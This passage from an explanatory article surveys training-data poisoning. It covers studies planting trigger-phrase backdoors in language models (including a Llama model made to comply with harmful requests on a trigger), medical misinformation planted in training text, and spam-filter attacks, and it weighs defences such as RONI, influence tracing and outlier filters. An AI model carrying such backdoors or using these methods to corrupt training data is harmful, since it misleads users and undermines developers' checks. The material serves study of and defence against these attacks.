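where N is the number of tokens in a text and p(wᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it. Random tokens have high perplexity. For 300 prompts, they compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and took an increase of more than 50 in perplexity as a successful attack.

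With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text didn't weaken the backdoor.

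The formula for the idealised classifier would suggest this result. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, more clean text gives the model no evidence against the attacker's behaviour. The formula does not explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, since that depends on how the network learns. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text.

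Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that makes a model do something complicated, such as take a series of harmful actions in a particular situation, might need more documents. The largest model in the experiment was also small compared with many commercial ones.

It's also unclear whether such backdoors would last. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues gave models a backdoor that made them switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. They then simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, which reduced the attack success rate to almost zero in one model and below 30% in another. But this training acted directly on the behaviour the backdoor produced, and developers who didn't know about the backdoor might not train on that behaviour.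 Earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish seemed to survive later training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

The 72 models provide little evidence about ordinary performance. Souly and colleagues checked that text written without the trigger stayed coherent, but they didn't run benchmarks on these models. A model can write coherent text and still answer more questions wrongly than it would have without the poisoning. Every model's training text also included at least 100 poisoned documents, so there was no clean model for comparison.

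### Benchmark scores of two backdoored language models

Souly and colleagues did run benchmarks on two other models. One was a version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. The researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter copy from near the end of pretraining and planted the German-switching backdoor by training it on five batches of entirely poisoned text, then trained it on 995 batches of clean text. Each batch held 1,024 passages, so the model trained on about 5,000 poisoned passages, roughly 20 times as many as in the 250-document attack.

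| Benchmark | Subject | Original model | Backdoored model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| SciQ | Science exams | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
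| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous sentences | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The average change is a loss of 0.04 points. The largest change is one point, on LogiQA, where rerunning the test on the original model gave a score 1.5 points above the published one. Both models did no better than guessing among LogiQA's four options, so this test could not reveal a loss of ability. The other tests are more informative and show no sign of damage.

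This is good evidence that a backdoor can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it comes from a single model. The clean training after the attack may also have reversed any side effects, and it had probably weakened the backdoor before Souly and colleagues ran the benchmarks.

The other model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to make it comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. It complied with 96% of these requests and with no harmful requests that lacked the trigger. They call this second result 100% "clean accuracy", but it measures whether the backdoor stays inactive, not whether the model's answers are correct. They also fine-tuned a copy on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, then tested all three versions on 100 questions from each benchmark.

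| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct answers | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct answers | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Both fine-tuned versions lost a lot of accuracy, and the clean one lost more. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the format of the questions. The fine-tuning examples had free-form answers, and the models afterwards had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The researchers suggest that the poisoned version may have kept more of its abilities because its training data were more varied.

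The poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original on ARC-Easy, but a developer would be wrong to blame the poison, because the version fine-tuned without it scored 25 points lower still. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions by accuracy would pick the one with the backdoor. The 25-point gap between them on ARC-Easy is too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 questions, though the 11-point gap on PIQA could be. The poisoned model refused more harmless questions, 39% against 29%, but with so few questions that difference could also be chance.

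Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning doesn't substantially affect the model's general capabilities. The Pythia results support this better than the Llama results, which mainly show that ordinary fine-tuning can change benchmark scores far more than a backdoor does.

### False medical claims in training text

To plant a falsehood, an attacker adds text that makes a false claim, and the model may then repeat the claim, without any trigger, to anyone who asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The misinformation covered topics including general medicine and neurosurgery, according to TechSpot. One document was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

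NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. It also reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models, which the team hadn't expected. A significant increase in risk isn't necessarily a large one, but a medical test should distinguish a model that gives more harmful advice from a clean one.

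One token in 100,000 is about six times the share that planted a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because nothing in clean text contradicts the attacker's behaviour after a secret trigger phrase, whereas the Pile already contains many true statements about medicine that compete with a false claim. In the idealised formula, the chance that the model repeats a false claim equals the share of text on that question that is false. With 100 false passages and 1,000 true ones, it would be about 9%. Adding clean text would therefore dilute a falsehood only if the text addressed the same question. Claims about rarely discussed subjects would be the easiest to plant, and a general medical benchmark is least likely to include questions about those subjects.

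*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, an earlier study, also gives evidence that adding one falsehood to a model need not damage its other knowledge. Its researchers inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a finished model's weights rather than by poisoning training data, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. They confirmed the effect on a set of 1,025 false facts.

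Alber and colleagues also built a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. While a model is in use, the check flags any of the model's statements that aren't supported by a knowledge graph, which is a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content that the poisoned models produced. NYU Langone says it works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

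Sensitivity, also called recall, doesn't account for false alarms. If 100 of a model's 10,000 answers were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, it would catch about 92 harmful answers and raise 495 false alarms. About five in six of its warnings would be wrong. The check also depends on the graph being complete and up to date. The graph may lack a new treatment or the details needed to catch a subtle falsehood about dosage.

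### What a larger or better-chosen benchmark would catch

Making a benchmark larger does little to expose a planted falsehood. If one medical question in 1,000 touches on the false claim, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a benchmark of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But even if the model gets all of these questions wrong, its overall score falls by at most 0.1 points, whatever the size of the benchmark. As calculated earlier, distinguishing such a small drop from chance can take more than a million questions.

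Asking questions about the affected subject helps much more. If a clean model gets 90 of 100 such questions right and the poisoned one gets 60, the gap is about five standard errors. But the developer has to know which subject to test. Writing 100 questions on each of 10,000 medical subjects would take a million questions with reliable answers, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests would also flag about 500 unaffected subjects. Checking whatever the model says against the knowledge graph avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to guess the subject in advance.

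A model that picks the right answer from four options may still make a planted false claim when a patient asks for advice in their own words. An attacker can also read a public benchmark, check which claims it tests, and plant others. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker never sees the customer's validation data.

A larger benchmark or a better choice of subjects is unlikely to reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, so a developer who tried a million of them would cover one in a billion. Asking about more subjects doesn't help either, because the model answers normally on every subject until the phrase appears.

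Some backdoors also respond to phrases that merely resemble the trigger, which makes them slightly easier for the developer to find. The backdoored Llama model behaved normally on only 93% of harmful requests that contained a similar phrase. The backdoored Pythia model also switched language after some similar phrases, but a short period of clean training largely stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that poisoning early in training therefore makes a backdoor harder to detect.

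Souly and colleagues cite earlier attacks triggered by a style of writing, a sentence structure or a mention of events after the model's release, rather than by a secret phrase. Ordinary users might produce such inputs unintentionally, and a varied benchmark could include some by chance. The backdoor would then cause errors on a recognisable group of questions, much as subpopulation poisoning does. A developer who thought to define that group could find the backdoor by scoring the group separately.

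A developer who happened to use the trigger that makes the model produce gibberish would recognise the problem at once, without knowing the right answer. Any user could see a false medical claim, but it reads like ordinary advice, and a patient who asks because they don't know the answer is unlikely to realise it's wrong and report it.

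## Tests of accuracy as a filter for bad training examples

Developers can also use accuracy earlier, when choosing training examples, by discarding any example that makes the model less accurate. The best-known method of this kind is RONI (Reject On Negative Impact). It works well against attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, but in experiments with attacks on a single input, it caught few or none of the poisoned examples.

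### How RONI works

The developer takes a small sample of training examples and a separate held-out sample with known labels. They train one model on the training sample and another on the same sample plus a candidate example, then score both on the held-out sample. Because a single comparison depends heavily on chance, they repeat this with several pairs of samples. The impact of a candidate x is the average change in accuracy,

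I(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ [A(Tᵢ + x, Qᵢ) − A(Tᵢ, Qᵢ)],

where m is the number of pairs and A(Tᵢ, Qᵢ) is the accuracy on held-out sample Qᵢ of a model trained on sample Tᵢ. The developer rejects x if accuracy falls by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose a developer tests two suspicious training emails using three pairs of samples, each with 100 held-out emails. One suspicious email is spam stuffed with ordinary words, and the other helps an attacker get a particular fraudulent invoice through the spam filter.

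| Pair of samples | Correct without the candidate | Correct with the word-stuffed email | Correct with the email that helps the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 83 | 90 |
| 2 | 88 | 80 | 89 |
| 3 | 91 | 85 | 90 |
| Average change | – | −7 | 0 |

With a threshold of three percentage points, the developer rejects the word-stuffed email and keeps the other one.

The training samples are small so that a single example can make a visible difference. One extra email makes up about 1% of a sample of 100, but only 0.002% of a training set of 50,000. However, a model trained on few examples is unstable, so harmless candidates can also change its score.

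Checking 50,000 examples with one pair of samples requires training the model 50,001 times, once for the original sample and once for each candidate. Three pairs require 150,003 trainings. This is practical for a simple spam filter, which learns by counting words. For a neural network that takes ten minutes to train, even one pair would take 347 days on a single machine.

### Two attacks on SpamBayes

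Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced RONI along with two attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives each word w a score,

P(w) = s(w)/[s(w) + h(w)],

where s(w) is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. It moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, then combines the most telling words into a score for the whole message. The filter labels the message legitimate, spam or "unsure".

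In both attacks, the attacker sends emails that really are spam and that the victim correctly labels as spam. The dictionary attack fills these emails with tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in two of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Its spam score is 0 before any adjustment for rarity. If the attacker adds 20 emails containing the word, about 1% of the total, its score rises to 0.91. The score of a more common word, found in 100 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of rare words, because they appear in too few other emails to outweigh the attacker's.

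In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (about 1%) were enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless to most people. The most effective practical version of the attack, which used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort, because the attack emails are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

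The focused attack targets one legitimate email. For example, a company competing for a contract might try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. When SpamBayes trains on this spam, it sharply raises the spam scores of those words and slightly lowers the scores of other words. It may then label the bid spam while still delivering most other mail.

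### RONI against the two attacks

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 examples of each of seven kinds of dictionary attack. They repeated each test five times, using training samples of 20 messages and held-out samples of 50. RONI flagged every attack email and none of the ordinary spam.

Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Half of the mail was spam, so this is more than a quarter of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in a held-out sample. An ordinary spam message could reduce the number by up to 4.4, so an attack email that did less damage than that would look like ordinary spam. RONI couldn't tell focused attack emails from ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues explain that focused attack emails affect a future message, so their effect may not show up in the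 mail already collected.

A later paper, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), gives figures for both attacks. The researchers used larger samples of 100 training and 100 held-out messages, and set the threshold from the measured impact of 50 messages set aside for calibration. They rejected a candidate if its impact was more than three standard deviations below the median. The table shows how often SpamBayes still recognised legitimate mail when about 1% of an inbox of 1,000 messages came from the attacker.

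| Attack | Mail tested | Recognised as legitimate without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All legitimate mail | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | All legitimate mail | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, online discussions | All legitimate mail | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word (simulated) | All legitimate mail | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, half of the words guessed | Target only | 5.8% | 19% |
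| Focused, all of the words guessed | Target only | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed every dictionary-attack email but was much less effective against focused-attack emails. It removed only 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them, probably because those attack emails overlapped more with ordinary mail. Even in the second case, four in five target emails were not classified as legitimate.

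RONI also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. In an inbox with 1,000 harmless messages and ten focused attack emails, it would discard about 30 of the harmless ones and at most two or three of the attacker's, so a developer who looked through the rejected mail would find little sign of an attack. With no attack, discarding harmless messages raised the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to 87% and lowered the share of legitimate mail it recognised by two points.

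Ordinary monitoring would also reveal the attacks that RONI stops. Calculated from the figures for the online-discussion version, overall accuracy fell from about 88% to 73% if half of all mail is spam and "unsure" counts as an error. Anyone testing the filter on clean mail would notice that drop. RONI still has an advantage because it identifies the emails responsible and removes them before the developer trains the final filter. However, it made training about 100 times slower in these experiments, and Barreno and colleagues warn that it might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

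### Defences run against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested RONI and two other defences against StingRay, their attack on a single chosen input. They didn't assume the developer had a clean held-out set, so they used a version of RONI that goes through the training data repeatedly. It removes the most damaging examples first, then lowers the threshold to look for subtler ones.

They also built a target-aware version, tRONI, which measures a training example's effect on the prediction for the attacker's target rather than on overall accuracy. The third defence, Micromodels, came from research on detecting intruders in computer networks. It divides the training data by time, trains a separate classifier on each period, and has the classifiers vote on which training examples look suspicious. An attack that lasts only a short time can corrupt only a few of the classifiers.

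The table gives the share of successful attacks that each defence fixed, then the performance drop ratio (PDR) after the defence removed examples. The PDR here is based on F1 scores.

| Application | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detection | 0%, PDR 0.98 | 15%, PDR 0.98 | Rejected all the training data |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 0%, PDR 0.97 | 40%, PDR 0.67 | 0%, PDR 0.33 |
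| Predicting data breaches | Did not finish | 20%, PDR 0.96 | 55%, PDR 0.91 |
| Image classification | Not feasible | Not feasible | No timestamps |

RONI fixed none of the attacks for which it finished. The malware result covers only 97 of the roughly 860 successful attacks, because RONI often failed to build small training samples that produced a working classifier, and then ran out of time. The 97 weren't a random selection, since they were the cases in which RONI could run at all. If they had been random, a result of zero would suggest that RONI fixes at most about 3% of such attacks. RONI also timed out on some of the exploit attacks. Nobody ran RONI or tRONI on images, because each would have needed more than 50,000 trainings at each threshold. Images were the application where StingRay did the most collateral damage and where a filter based on accuracy had the most to find.

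The other defences did better but also removed useful data. Micromodels suits breach prediction because many of the features describe changes over time. It fixed more than half of those attacks, but the PDR fell to 0.91, compared with 0.98 under the attack alone. In exploit prediction, tRONI reduced the classifier's F1 score by a third while undoing some of the effects of an attack that rarely worked. Micromodels correctly identified the poisoned examples there but fixed no attacks. It had also discarded many real examples of exploited flaws, so the remaining data may not have been enough for the classifier to recognise the target as one.

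In a separate test on the malware detector, lowering the threshold made both versions of RONI catch more poisoned examples but also reject more harmless ones. Lowering it isn't a lasting solution, because an attacker who knows about the filter can respond by making examples with a smaller impact. StingRay already estimates each example's impact before using it, although the estimate can be wrong when the attacker sees only part of the training data.

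### Small effects and a missing target

RONI tests examples one at a time, but a targeted attack can succeed without depending on any single example. Suppose an attacker needs 20 poisoned emails to get an invoice through an email filter, and sends 30. If the developer adds any one of them to clean data, the filter still blocks the invoice, and if the developer removes any one from the poisoned data, the invoice still gets through. Each email appears to have no effect, although the 30 together change the outcome. StingRay deliberately makes more examples than it needs in case the developer filters some out.

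The malware attacks show how small these effects can be. They used 77 poisoned apps on average and, by the earlier estimate, added about 9 errors per 10,000 apps. On a test set of about 49,000 apps, that is roughly 44 more errors, or slightly more than half an error per poisoned app. RONI's small training samples magnify both the effect of each app and the noise.

The developer could test several examples together, but that would reveal their combined effect only on inputs in the held-out data. If the invoice isn't in that data, and the 30 emails affect nothing else, accuracy stays the same whether the developer adds one of them or all 30. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, describe RONI as based on the assumption that a poisoned example necessarily hurts accuracy. That assumption fits dictionary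 emails but not emails that only help one invoice.

Collateral damage can reveal an attack if the developer tests the malicious images as a group. StingRay's image attack used an average of 16 images and caused about 230 extra errors per 10,000, so adding all 16 should visibly lower accuracy. But there are around 10⁶² ways to choose 16 images from 50,000, and the developer doesn't know which to test. Testing groups is practical only if the developer has a reason to group particular images, for instance because one contributor supplied all the suspicious ones.

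### Why tRONI needs to know the target

tRONI avoids the problem of the missing target because the developer supplies the target, along with its correct label. It draws small training samples that produce classifiers which label the target correctly. It then adds a candidate example to each sample, trains again, and counts how many of the new classifiers get the target wrong. If too many do, it rejects the candidate. Without the target there are no predictions to count, and without its correct label the developer can't tell which of them are mistakes.

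A developer might have this information after an attack succeeds. If an accountant reports that a fraudulent invoice got through, the developer can use tRONI to look for the training emails responsible. This can help prevent a repeat of the failure, but the first invoice has already got through.

Some targets are predictable. A bank could list messages that its filter must always block, then run the trained filter on them to see whether any get through. Running tRONI for each message would require retraining and isn't needed for this check, but it would be useful for finding the cause if a message gets through. The vulnerability measures in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* could help a developer choose which known messages to watch, but the list can't include an invoice that only the attacker has seen.

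Even with the target, tRONI tests candidates one at a time. It fixed 40% of the exploit attacks, which used seven poisoned examples on average; 20% of the breach attacks, which used 18; and 15% of the malware attacks, which used 77. This pattern is consistent with tRONI doing worse when an attacker spreads the effect over more examples, though the applications also differ in other ways. Suciu and colleagues cite the small number of poisoned examples as one reason for tRONI's partial success on exploits.

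### Better estimates of each example's effect

A natural objection is that RONI measures the effect of each example badly, and that a better measurement would find what it misses. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, use randomised experiments to do this. They train many models on random subsets of the data, then use a statistical regression to work out how the presence of each example changes some behaviour of the model. They call the result the average marginal effect (AME),

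AMEₙ = E[U(S + n) − U(S)].

Here n is a training example, S is a random subset that doesn't contain it, and E is the average over many such subsets, which range from small to large. U(S) measures the behaviour of a model trained on S. The developer chooses the measure, which can be accuracy on a test set or the model's confidence in a particular label for one input.

Averaging an example's effect over subsets solves the problem of redundant examples. For any one of the 30 poisoned emails, some subsets contain exactly 19 of the others, and adding that email to them lets the invoice through. If every subset size is equally likely, the AME is the same as the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides an outcome among the participants who produced it. The 30 emails are interchangeable and together change the outcome from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/30 for this prediction.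 Removing a single email from the full training set would have given it a value of zero.

Lin and colleagues studied a network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of them poisoned. Removing up to half of the training data at random didn't affect the network's wrong prediction for a poisoned test image. The prediction changed only with subsets containing about 10% to 50% of the data, which would have included 5 to 25 of the poisoned images on average. A method that removes one image at a time from the full set would therefore not identify any image as the cause.

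The table shows the method's precision and recall in flagging poisoned items when the researchers trained every model from scratch. The number of models comes from the formula that Lin and colleagues give for each experiment.

| Experiment | Poisoned items | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 4,960 images | About 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | About 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
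| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | About 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| False labels, handwritten characters | 10 of 3,578 contributors | About 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |

These results are much better than tRONI's. Nearly everything the method flagged was poisoned, and when Lin and colleagues planted three different backdoors in one network, it usually traced each wrong prediction to the right set of images. The method also needs far fewer trainings than testing every example separately, and it can reuse the same trained models to investigate many predictions.

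In every case, though, the researchers started with an input that the poisoned model had misclassified and asked which training data caused the error. For the backdoors, this input was an image that already contained the trigger. The number of models also depended on the number of poisoned items, which the researchers knew because they had planted them. These experiments show that a developer can investigate a failure once it is known, but not that they can discover it in the first place.

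The method can use overall accuracy instead, but then it loses the signal that made it work. The Shapley value of a training example for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual test inputs,

Vₙ(accuracy) = (1/m) Σⱼ Vₙ(j),

where m is now the number of test inputs and Vₙ(j) is the value of example n for a correct prediction on input j. If the invoice is one of 10,000 test emails, each poisoned email changes accuracy by 1/30 × 1/10,000, or one part in 300,000. That is about 450 times smaller than the standard deviation in accuracy between Jordan's clean CIFAR-10 runs. If the invoice isn't in the test set, and the attack has no collateral damage, the value is exactly zero. No amount of extra computing can improve on an estimate of zero that is correct.

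Measuring each training example's effect on accuracy would more easily find an attack that also lowers overall accuracy. If the 2.3-point loss from StingRay's image attack is divided equally among 16 images, each lowers accuracy by about 0.14 points, close to one standard deviation between Jordan's runs. Repeated training could detect an effect that size. But Lin and colleagues need relatively few models only because they assume that few training examples matter to the behaviour they measure. That assumption is reasonable for one strange prediction but harder to defend for overall accuracy, since a great many examples each contribute a little to it.

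Data valuation also depends on what is measured. It often aims to price data by how much each contributor improves a model, so accuracy on held-out data is a sensible measure. In one experiment, for example, *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) defines the value of a set of data as the held-out accuracy of a classifier trained on it. A low value can reveal data that make the model worse in general, but not data that change only one prediction outside the held-out set.

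The Shapley values of training examples also depend on the quality of the validation data. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise only to the validation set, and the values shrank towards zero. Their classifier labels an input according to the most similar training examples, and the noise changed which examples counted as most similar. A developer using Shapley values to filter out poison would then have a smaller gap between harmful and harmless examples in which to set a threshold.

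Valuing all of a contributor's data together would reduce the number of items to test and capture the combined effect of many poisoned examples. But contributors can manipulate the groups. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* describes a "shell company" attack, in which one contributor poses as several. Suppose two contributors supply equally good data, and any part of either contribution is enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 98%. Each deserves credit for 24 of the 48 points gained. If one splits its data among four shell companies, the credit is divided equally among five groups at 9.6 points each, and the owner of the shells gets 38.4. An attacker could similarly split poisoned examples among many accounts so that no single account has much effect.

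In federated learning, where contributors keep their data and help train a shared model, they can manipulate the measurement more directly. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a contributor can misreport its data while the system is valuing each contribution. The paper proposes a valuation method designed to remove the incentive to misreport, but leaves for later work the case of a contributor who wants both to inflate its data's value and to attack the model.

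## What finer checks detect and where they fail

Finer checks examine one class, one training example or one prediction. In experiments, some of them caught attacks that overall accuracy would miss. But each one works only if the developer already has relevant information, such as a list of groups to watch, a trustworthy copy of the data or an input that an attacker may have targeted.

### Accuracy on classes, groups and chosen cases

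Checking per-class accuracy takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has the test results and only needs to sort them by class. Among the traffic-sign networks that Gu and colleagues backdoored, the one with sticker C was 0.2 points more accurate overall than the clean network but 3.6 points less accurate on speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker wanted stop signs to receive. Part of that drop may be due to chance. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a 3.6-point drop would take about 1,100 speed-limit signs in each test set, while a 12-point drop like the one with sticker B would take about 120.

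Apart from small samples in rare classes, the main problem is again false alarms from repeated testing. At the 5% level, testing ten classes gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and testing 1,000 classes gives about 50 false alarms.

*Poisoned Acoustics* includes a table of which controls catch each of its two attacks on the vehicle classifier, based on Dahme's judgement because he didn't test the controls. It lists per-class scores as catching the relabelled trucks but not the backdoor. This conflicts with his own results, because the backdoored network also misclassified nearly all the unmarked trucks. Per-class scores do miss a backdoor that doesn't change how the network classifies unmarked inputs, as in the experiments with handwritten digits.

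An attacker may also pick a group that doesn't match any class. A developer can search for failing groups by clustering the test set on the network's features and comparing the model's accuracy on each cluster with an earlier model's. Jagielski and colleagues used similar clustering to choose groups to attack. In their face experiment with all layers retrained, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 38.5 percentage points of accuracy. In a cluster of 33 test images, that is about 14 errors instead of one. Chance would produce such a rise in about one comparison in 10,000, so it would stand out even among 100 clusters. When they retrained only the last layer, the loss was 13.2 points, or five or six extra errors among about 41 images. Several of 100 unattacked clusters could change that much by chance.

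This assumes that the earlier model is clean and that the developer's clusters match the attacker's. Without an earlier model, the developer can only look for clusters with low accuracy, and clean models have those too. Suppose a model is 96.3% accurate on every kind of face, and the developer divides 6,000 test images into 100 equal clusters. The worst cluster would typically have six or seven errors in its 60 images, an accuracy of about 89%.

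A fixed set of high-stakes cases, such as the bank's list of messages that must be blocked, directly tests an attack's likely targets. If clean models never get these cases wrong, a single failure is reason to investigate. But if the cases were as hard as Jordan's CIFAR-10 images, about 2% of the answers would change from right to wrong between two clean runs, so a list of 500 would produce about ten false alarms at each retraining.

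The developer could keep only the cases that clean models always classify correctly. But *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found that these also tend to be the hardest to attack, so a list with few false alarms would leave out the easiest targets.

### Hashes and signed datasets

A hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. A developer who records the hash of every training file can recompute the hashes later and find any file that has changed. The check takes little computing and almost never flags an unchanged file, but it can't distinguish an attack from an honest correction.

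*Poisoned Acoustics* proposes protecting a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. For each clip i, the developer computes

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ | yᵢ | aᵢ | bᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, idᵢ is the clip's identifier, yᵢ is its label, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the hashes of the recording and the spectrogram. The vertical bars mean that the developer joins these items together. The developer then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the root. Changing a single label changes the root. The developer signs the root with a secret key and can publish it in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Before training, a program recomputes the root and stops if it doesn't match. Checking one clip out of 9,600 against the root takes about 14 hashes.

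Hashes and signatures would stop an insider from relabelling 48 trucks after the developer had signed the dataset. They wouldn't stop a labelling contractor who had already labelled those trucks as cars, because the signed record would contain the false labels. Dahme includes a compromised labelling company among his possible attackers, but still concludes that hashes and signatures are the only reliable defences. They also wouldn't stop a spam email or a false medical article that was already harmful when the developer collected it.

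Hashes help against an attacker who buys an expired web domain that a published dataset links to. If the publisher recorded each page's hash along with its address, the developer would notice if the new owner substituted other material. But the developer would also have to reject or recheck every page that its owner had innocently updated.

### Outliers in the training data

If the data may have been bad from the start, the developer can look for training examples that don't resemble the rest. A simple method is to remove the examples farthest from the average of their class. Spam stuffed with 90,000 words would stand out even in the raw data, but a picture of a dog with a few faint changes would not, so many methods use the features that a network computes. In the feature-collision attack, for example, the poisoned dog picture has features close to those of the target fish and far from those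 of the other dogs.

Deep k-NN removes training images whose nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites a result in which Deep k-NN discarded an average of 4.3% of the clean images when defending against convex polytope, the related attack described earlier. In a training set of 25,000 images, that would be more than 1,000 harmless ones.

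A method like this could also backfire against subpopulation poisoning. If the attacker adds two mislabelled examples for every genuine member of a group, most of a genuine member's neighbours carry the false label. The filter would then tend to remove the genuine examples and keep the poisoned ones.

Spectral signatures, a method that Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced in 2018, looks for a direction in feature space that the poisoned examples share. The developer takes all the examples with one label, computes their features r(x), subtracts the average r̄, and finds the direction v in which they vary most. Each example's score is

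s(x) = [(r(x) − r̄) · v]².

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 images labelled "dog" contain the same trigger. The network learns to respond strongly to the trigger, so the biggest difference among these images may be whether they contain it. If so, the 100 poisoned images get the highest scores. If the developer removes the 150 highest-scoring images, they lose at least 50 clean ones. In a class with no poisoned images, all 150 removed images are clean.

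The developer therefore needs a rough idea of how much poison there is. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that choosing this threshold is a common problem for methods that filter training data, because removing too little leaves the attack working and removing too much makes the model less accurate. Van, Carey and Wu (2023) add in *HINT* that these filters assume only a small fraction of the data is malicious.

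Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some detection methods assume poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space. These methods work against a broad range of attacks. But an attacker who knows about them can design poisoned examples that don't separate, and earlier researchers demonstrated such an attack.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

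Lin and colleagues traced known errors to the training data by training about a thousand or more models. Hammoudeh and Lowd need only one training run, during which the developer saves several copies of the model. Their method also tries to find the attacker's target. An ordinary prediction depends weakly on many examples and strongly on very few. An attacker who adds only a few examples can change a prediction only if those examples influence it unusually strongly.

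They measure the influence of training example i on the prediction for input x by gradient aggregated similarity (GAS),

GAS(i, x) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) × (gᵢ · gₓ)/(‖gᵢ‖ ‖gₓ‖).

The sum covers the saved copies of the model. For each copy t, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and gₓ is the gradient of the loss on x with the label that the finished model gave it. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the training steps at that point, and b is the number of examples used in each step. The fraction is the same cosine that the gradient-matching attack uses to design poisoned images. Similar earlier measures didn't divide by the lengths of the gradients, which shrink as a model learns an example, so they tended to overlook poisoned examples that the model had learned well.

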